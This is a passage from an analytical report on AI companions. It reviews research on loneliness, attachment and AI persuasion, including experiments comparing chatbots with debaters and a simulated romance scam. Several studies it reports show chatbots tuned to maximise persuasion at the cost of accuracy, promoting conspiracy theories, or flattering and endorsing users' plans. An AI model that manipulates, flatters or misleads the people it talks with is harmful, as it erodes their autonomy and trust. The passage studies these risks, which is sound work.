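Other experiments have found that companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Singapore Management University describes an experiment in which people who vented to an AI felt less negative emotion afterwards than people who vented in writing. These results don't conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, who also found that mood improved right after a conversation, because a companion can repeatedly give short-term relief without leaving its user any less lonely a month later. Short-term relief may be enough for the attachment premise, since it gives people a reason to come back.

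Studies that follow people for longer are less encouraging and harder to interpret. OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes the results as mixed, with short-term relief for some people but more loneliness and emotional reliance among those who used the chatbot heavily or for emotional expression. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

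Researchers can partly address this by checking whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, apparently about the same study, quotes the researchers' conclusion, from an analysis they called exploratory, that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that chatbot use may then make them lonelier. In a second analysis, greater chatbot use did not lead to a later decline in social connection. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. If the effect does run both ways, a companion service would tend to keep the users who are most isolated from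 other opinions, which matters more for persuasion than the average effect on loneliness.

The largest study of what people tell companions is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. Only 12% of the users chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who said they came mainly for entertainment also sought emotional support. Surveys that ask only for a main reason will therefore miss many people who use chatbots for companionship.

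More intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing overall. But at the same intensity of use, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Users with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but that companionship did not appear to make up for the lack of close relationships.

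The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot support co-author Diyi Yang's statement, quoted by Stanford (2026) when it announced the paper, that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Zhang and colleagues note that people with low wellbeing may be the ones who seek companionship and disclose the most. The finding about disclosure is also fragile, because it held for the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose but not for the larger group who merely described their chatbot as a companion. The gap in wellbeing was −0.48 in the main analysis but −0.22, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero, in one that took account of the size of users' social networks and left out intensity. Whether or not chatbots lower wellbeing, the chat histories show that companion services hold very sensitive material about people who are struggling.

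### Teenagers and people who cannot stop

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included anyone under 18. Much of what researchers know about teenagers' use of AI companions comes from what teenagers write online. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to be by someone aged 13 to 17. The posts described comfort, a feeling of recognition and practice for real relationships, but also companions that replaced friends and disrupted schoolwork. Many writers knew that the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, obligation or grief towards it. Labels that remind users they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to prevent attachment.

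These posts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. The researchers searched 895,600 posts for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users were less likely to appear. In a test, the language model was correct for 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has little access to real conversations, so it uses simulated users and court documents from cases of alleged harm.

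Some adults report more serious trouble. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments, in which people wrote that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried to quit and failed. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began to confide in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. She recovered with medication, sleep, therapy and less time with the chatbot. She had also been under heavy stress and sleeping badly, and the psychiatrists say one case cannot establish the cause.

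### The dispute over addiction

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that there is too little evidence of the negative consequences and impaired functioning that the diagnosis requires. Their paper is about "ChatGPT addiction", but the objection applies to companions as well. Someone who misses a companion, thinks about it during the day and feels better after talking to it would score high on several signs of addiction, but people also respond to close friends in these ways.

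Existing questionnaires make the problem worse. Many are scales for internet or smartphone addiction with the name of the technology changed. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a chatbot for tasks such as writing, and others measure a strong bond but not dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli, 2026) reviewed eight studies of emotional dependence on AI and found that only three measured it as attachment. The other five used addiction frameworks, even though they were studying attachment.

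In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for six standard signs of addiction in 8,207 interactions described by Reddit users. They renamed one sign, tolerance, "attachment to chatbot", which blurs the line between attachment and dependence. Tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, which is different from having a bond with it. Users who treated the AI as a romantic partner often described mood changes and strong attachment, but disruption to daily life came up more often when the AI acted as a coach (25%) or guardian. So the companions people love most may not be the ones that interfere most with their lives, though the researchers identified these signs from posts rather than from diagnoses.

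The evidence as a whole is thin. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it, rating 16 as weaker evidence, six as moderate and none higher. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might grade some of them differently, but most of the studies discussed here do share the common weakness of surveying people only once.

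The critics are probably right that no distinct addiction to companions has been established. That matters a great deal to clinicians but less to the argument about mass influence, because an operator needs only users who return regularly and would be sorry to leave, whether or not they have lost control of their behaviour. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a few minutes a day with a companion can produce a mild attachment of this kind in ordinary adults within a month. The trial did not follow participants after it ended, so it does not show whether such bonds last for years.

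### Attachment to one companion or to companions in general

An operator's hold over its users also depends on whether they could be just as happy with a rival product. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, proposes studying this separately from the strength of the bond. Its hypothesis, which still needs testing, is that people suffer lasting distress when they cannot adapt to losing one particular AI relationship, even if an equally capable assistant is available.

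Some evidence suggests that users' bonds transfer fairly easily from one companion to another. Hwang and colleagues found that within three weeks, companion users came to see a generic chatbot much as they saw their own companions. In the four-week trial, access to past conversations had little effect on most outcomes, and relationship-seeking models seemed to remember more than the others even when they had no memory. In the first month, then, a companion's manner, which a rival can copy, seems to matter more than shared history. Bonds may transfer less easily for people who have confided in one companion for years, and some Replika users were distressed when the company changed its companions' behaviour in 2023.

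If users can transfer their bond to another companion, those who dislike what theirs has started to say can switch, and competition would limit what any operator could do. If they can't, they might tolerate a lot before leaving. None of these studies changed a companion's behaviour partway through to see who would stay.

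## How persuasive conversational AI is

Users who are attached to an AI companion come back to it, but its operator may not be able to change their minds. The first half of the leverage premise is that chatbots can persuade people at all. Researchers can test this by having a chatbot argue for a position with people who have no prior relationship with it. Most of these experiments use overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly devoted to the argument.

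### The largest experiments

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues, on subjects such as housing, immigration and taxation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

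The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. Conversation itself accounted for part of this. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 moved participants' ratings by 6.9 points, and talking to the model instead moved them by 3.6 points more. With GPT-4o, conversation added 2.9 points.

The evidence on balance favours conversation over single messages, though not every study has found a benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments were large enough to detect a difference of three points, which a smaller study could easily miss. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also concluded that conversations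 of several turns may have an advantage over single messages.

Opinions about candidates seem to move less than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Most voters already knew a lot about both candidates, whereas many people have hardly thought about a given housing policy. An operator would probably find it easier to shift opinion on an obscure referendum question than in a presidential race.

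### Training, prompting and personal details

Larger models are slightly more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Developers' work after that initial training mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

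Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no detectable difference. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8.

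The reward model made one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help. A companion service has far more conversations to learn from than these researchers did. But it would also need to know what users thought before and after each conversation to train a reward model the same way.

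Changing the instructions took fewer resources than training and worked about as well. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including one that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. That basic instruction produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. The two strategies that did worse than the basic instruction were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the listener's views before making any argument. Deep canvassing is the closest of the eight to what a companion does, so its poor result is some evidence against the idea that listening well makes a chatbot persuasive. However, the participants had only just started talking to the chatbot. The next section covers experiments on warmth and familiarity.

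Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others also had details such as age, ideology and party. Much of the worry about companions concerns messages tailored to one user. These results suggest that knowing someone's age and party does little to make a chatbot more persuasive. They do not show whether it would help to know what a user fears or whom they have fallen out with, which a companion may learn over months.

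### Champion debaters and the effect of speed

Effects of 9 or 10 points are hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on facts.

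Among the human persuaders, the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could win up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who had competed to change strangers' minds.

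| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, which covered everyone in the table except the canvassers, even the most persuasive person had a smaller estimated effect than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

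The researchers then tried to help the debaters by giving 43 of them eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see what it would have written at any point, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5), and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

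Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

### Why the number of claims seems to matter

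The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once they accounted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness. In the earlier *Science* experiments, strategies that produced more claims were also generally more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

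The AI's lead over the debaters appears to come from the amount of information it can supply, and much less from eloquence or charm. Participants' ratings fit this account. When the researchers limited the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 7 points, and they found the AI more humanlike.

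The experiment does not prove that claims are the cause. The limit changed both length and speed, and a participant who waits 92 seconds for a short reply may lose interest. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims. If claims do matter, each may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents.

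People may also resist an AI less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. This could explain some of the AI's lead over the debaters if participants in that comparison guessed they were talking to an AI, which is easy to guess when a 300-word reply arrives within a second.

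Presenting many facts helps AI persuade, but a companion that answered a remark about rent with three dozen facts about housing policy would stop sounding like a friend. This may limit companions' influence. However, the slowed-down AI wrote messages of ordinary length and was still about as persuasive as coached debating champions. A companion could also spread its claims over many evenings, though none of these experiments tested whether the effects would add up.

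### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect on opinion reached 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

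False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in other comparisons, inaccurate claims also added no extra persuasiveness once the total number of claims was taken into account. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model runs out of good facts when it has to produce many quickly.

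Accuracy matters more when the position is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. An accuracy rule would make it harder for an operator to spread a conspiracy theory. It would do much less to stop an operator from arguing for one side of a tax dispute, where a model can cite plenty of true facts that favor that side and leave out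 the rest.

Users have trouble catching the errors. In the comparison with expert humans, people whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect that it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Warnings about bias offer some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Research by Jillian Fisher, who is quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, suggests that people who know more about how AI works are harder for it to persuade.

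### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a rating scale without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the share of a small bonus that participants gave to the organisation by about 5 percentage points.

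The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight strategies at producing signatures, though they still raised the share of people who signed by 16 percentage points. A combination of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and helping the person plan exactly when and how to act, raised it by 24.

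Opinions moved mostly among participants who had not already supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who had. An operator might therefore gain more by getting sympathetic users to act than by trying to convert opponents. A companion that knows its users' views could tell which users are sympathetic, and a friendly reminder to vote or sign would look much less suspicious than an argument.

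The study of expert persuaders included a similar test with donations. Its canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and they asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what each donation would achieve, raised it by 21.3 pence.

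*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which talking to ChatGPT had no clear effect on how much people chose to give to charity. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who had no advice. These differences were small enough to be chance. Yet participants had rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. People can evidently rate a chatbot's advice highly without acting on it, so a user's trust in a companion is a poor measure of its influence.

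The groups had only about 150 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but sample size does not explain the whole contrast. The reported figures imply that, compared with no advice, the AI changed donations by between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1. If it had raised donations by the same share of the money as Claude did, the rise would have been about £20.

The better explanation is that nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade. When the researchers asked it directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90, because it adapted to what each user already wanted. It endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The stakes and procedure also differed. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part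 of £97, even when the £97 is only a possible prize. Participants who received advice had first written down an amount, and most stayed close to it.

If this explanation is right, a chatbot that flatters its users will mostly leave their choices unchanged until someone gives it a goal. The operator's instructions would then matter more than the users' opinion of the chatbot.

### How long the effects last

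Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Science* experiments, participants who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the effect after one month. In September 2026, after a median of ten months, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with expert humans. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

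These results suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and more slowly later. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost none would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰ is about 0.01%). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and instructions. The effect on generosity did not last as long. When participants in the Save the Children experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to what they gave.

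An effect of 1.9 points from one fourteen-minute conversation is small, but it is surprising that any of it lasted ten months. The fading might hardly matter to an operator with a deadline, such as an election, who could hold the conversations in the final week. An operator that wanted a lasting change would have to keep returning to the subject. Companions are better suited to that than canvassers because their users come back on their own. These experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, increase it or annoy people.

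### People paid to pay attention

The large British experiments, all led by Kobi Hackenburg, relied on people who had signed up for paid studies. In the comparison with expert humans, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a policy that the researchers had chosen. Few people would do this unpaid. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot might suggest.

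Participants in the *Science* experiments could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they continued for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. But they had agreed to take part in a study and expected to be asked for their opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much this setting can matter. A single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but persuasion hidden in people's everyday use of a chatbot had little effect, partly because persuasive conversations seldom arose. A companion already has its users' attention, which removes part of this obstacle, but users come to it to talk about their own lives.

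## Whether rapport makes an AI more persuasive

The chatbots in those experiments persuaded people who had no history with them. Companions are a special danger only if the relationship makes them more persuasive, which is the second half of the leverage premise. Suppose Maya has talked to her companion most evenings for a year, and it tells her that a proposed rent law would hurt people like her. She might believe the companion because it speaks kindly, because it relates the law to her own flat, because its advice has turned out well before, or because she is fond of it.

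People who worry about companions often use "trust" to cover a warm tone, personalisation, a record of good advice and a bond with the user. Any chatbot could quickly be given the first two, because a warm tone takes one line of instructions and personalisation takes a short file about the user. The other two take longer to build, and only products that people keep returning to can develop them. If tone and personalisation account for most of the extra persuasion that comes from rapport, companions are no more dangerous than other chatbots.

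### A warm tone

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to approve or reject a budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Experts had recommended the budget, which set money aside for the project's risks and left less for other public services. Participants made their decision and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they repeated the decision and the rating.

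All the assistants used the same prewritten arguments, but some opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis, and some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The plain assistant, with neither feature, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only praise and emojis, or only personal analogies, made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences in style did not detectably change what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used.

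Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants wanted an accurate judgment, and that praise or personal references may have seemed like a sales tactic. The analogies also added about 21 words irrelevant to the budget. After the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer clearly different from zero. Participants also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm, so the experiment compared a friendly assistant with an effusive one.

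A warm tone seemed to make a chatbot's wrong answers more persuasive in one quiz. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and participants could check its answers anywhere. Half saw neutral answers, and half saw the same answers rewritten with "Amazing question!", emotional words and emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the same answer. But participants with the warm chatbot were not clearly less accurate on those questions, and across all six questions the effect on agreement was small enough to be due to chance.

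The warm tone had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers, and checking depended mostly on the person. A browser extension showed that 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, and those who said they trusted chatbots checked less. An operator that wanted users to accept false claims might therefore gain more from finding the users who never check than from making its chatbot friendlier.

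The quiz and the flood experiment may have had different results because participants in the flood experiment had an expert assessment to set against the assistant's arguments, while many people in the quiz had no idea of the answer. Friendliness may sway people who have little else to judge by. That would be worrying given Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth training makes models wrong more often. However, both experiments tested greetings and emojis, which are a small part of what makes a companion seem warm.

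A chatbot's wider personality made little difference either. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each person's chatbot had one of eight personalities, combining optimism or pessimism, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would donate, and the amounts did not differ clearly between personalities. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate slightly more after talking to them, so a chatbot that people like less isn't necessarily less effective.

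In the same experiment, participants gave about €1 more for each extra point of closeness they felt towards the chatbot, which seems to favour rapport. But Genç and colleagues did not assign closeness at random, and they measured it after the donation. Someone who cares about wildlife might both give generously and warm to a chatbot that speaks up for animals. People may also feel closer to a chatbot because they have just agreed to its request.

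### Personalisation and repeated contact

Personal details added less than half a point to persuasion in the British political experiments described earlier, but those were single conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For a random third, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. For another third, it had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the rest, it had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, habits and personality.

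Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Repeated sessions seemed to matter more, as closeness rose by 0.15 points a session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and said they were more willing to follow its advice.

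On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people with an unpersonalised one, by 0.34 points if the chatbot had memory and 0.39 if it had their survey profile. In the group without personalisation, four further sessions raised willingness by about as much (4 × 0.08 = 0.32). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know someone can feel intrusive. This cannot fully explain the result, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. Its instructions about how to personalise may have changed its advice in some other way.

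The study is weaker evidence about repetition than about personalisation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to kinds of personalisation but gave everyone all five sessions. Each day also had its own topic, so the later topics may have suited the chatbot better. The chatbot was also helping people with their own relationships, which is very different from trying to change their minds about a law. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues assigned a relationship-seeking manner at random and found that it slightly increased reliance, but people can rely on an AI for comfort without adopting its opinions.

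Personalisation could still help an operator indirectly. The number of personal disclosures rose faster over the days among participants whose chatbot had a memory than among those without personalisation. Even if the operator gained nothing by mentioning these details in an argument, it could use them to decide which users to approach and when.

### A record of being right

People might be more likely to believe a companion that has given them good advice for months. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a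 good or bad record, and the fifth tested whether that record affected how persuasive the adviser was.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students found out the right answer after each conversation. Some received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which named an answer but gave no reasons. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

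| What students received | After an AI that had always been right | After an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

A record of being right made the AI much more persuasive to students who received feedback. Without feedback, it made no clear difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the AI that had always been wrong could be chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, students answered questions they were unsure about, and the AI persuaded about 90% of them whether it had been right every time, half the time or never.

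Students may have trusted a source with a good record because they had learned it was reliable, not because of rapport. A good record also helped hints, and nobody builds rapport with a line of text that names an answer. It multiplied the odds of success by about 5 for hints and 8 for conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence is not conclusive, because there was also a second measure, the change in students' confidence. On that measure, the benefit of a good record was about twice as large for conversations as for hints (37 points against 18), a difference that was only just unlikely to be chance.

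The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is no clear difference. The human advisers were strangers who often couldn't explain why an answer was right, so they may not have had the advantage in rapport that people might be expected to have over a chatbot. The conversations were also short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment, so the experiments provide little evidence about friendship.

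GPT-5 already had an advantage the first time an adviser disagreed with a participant, when it succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in an AI adviser tends to start high and fall when they see it make mistakes.

A companion's long record may therefore matter less than it seems. Maya will probably never find out for certain whether the companion was right about the rent law. If she doesn't, an operator would not need to spend months earning her confidence, and a companion that had misled her for months might lose little of it. She does get feedback on smaller things. If she follows its advice on wording a message to her sister and the reply is friendly, she has some reason to respect its judgment. None of the experiments tested whether confidence earned this way carries over to politics, because all five conversations were about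 the same kinds of question.

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success in 3,563 conversations. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's first message included flattery, even after they accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than the older model used in the other experiments and was still very persuasive.

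### The romance-scam simulation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these studies to testing a bond. It imitated the early stages of a romance scam, in which a criminal befriends someone online before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people each texted with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. The conversations were friendly, not romantic, and both partners tried to build trust. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

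The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner, especially emotional trust, and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener. After the researchers revealed the truth, another wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

With 22 people, these percentages amount to about 10 who installed the AI's app and 4 who installed the human's. Because each participant had both partners, the proper comparison is between those who complied only with the AI and those who complied only with the human. If all 4 who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then 6 people complied only with the AI and none only with the human, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the two groups did not overlap, the split would be 10 to 4, and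 the probability would be about 18%. There is therefore some doubt about whether the AI was more persuasive at all.

The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, and some participants may have found the AI's productivity app more useful than the humans' puzzle app. The human partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their regular jobs, so they may have been less attentive than a real friend or a real scammer. Gressel and colleagues also required participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI didn't have to hold their interest.

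Two further limits matter more for companions. Participants thought they were making a human friend, whereas people who use Replika or ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI. The study also compared an AI with a person after the same week of contact, so it cannot show how much that week contributed. It would have needed another group whom the AI asked to install the app on the first day, because 46% of them might have agreed then too.

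### Why a bond might matter

Real romance scams often take months, and criminals would hardly spend that long befriending people if it weren't profitable. A bond could help the operator without making any single argument more convincing. People talk more to a partner they like, as the participants in the scam simulation did to the AI, so they hear more of its arguments and requests. An attached user might believe each claim no more readily than a stranger would and still change more over a year. Under the six premises, that would be an advantage in delivery rather than leverage.

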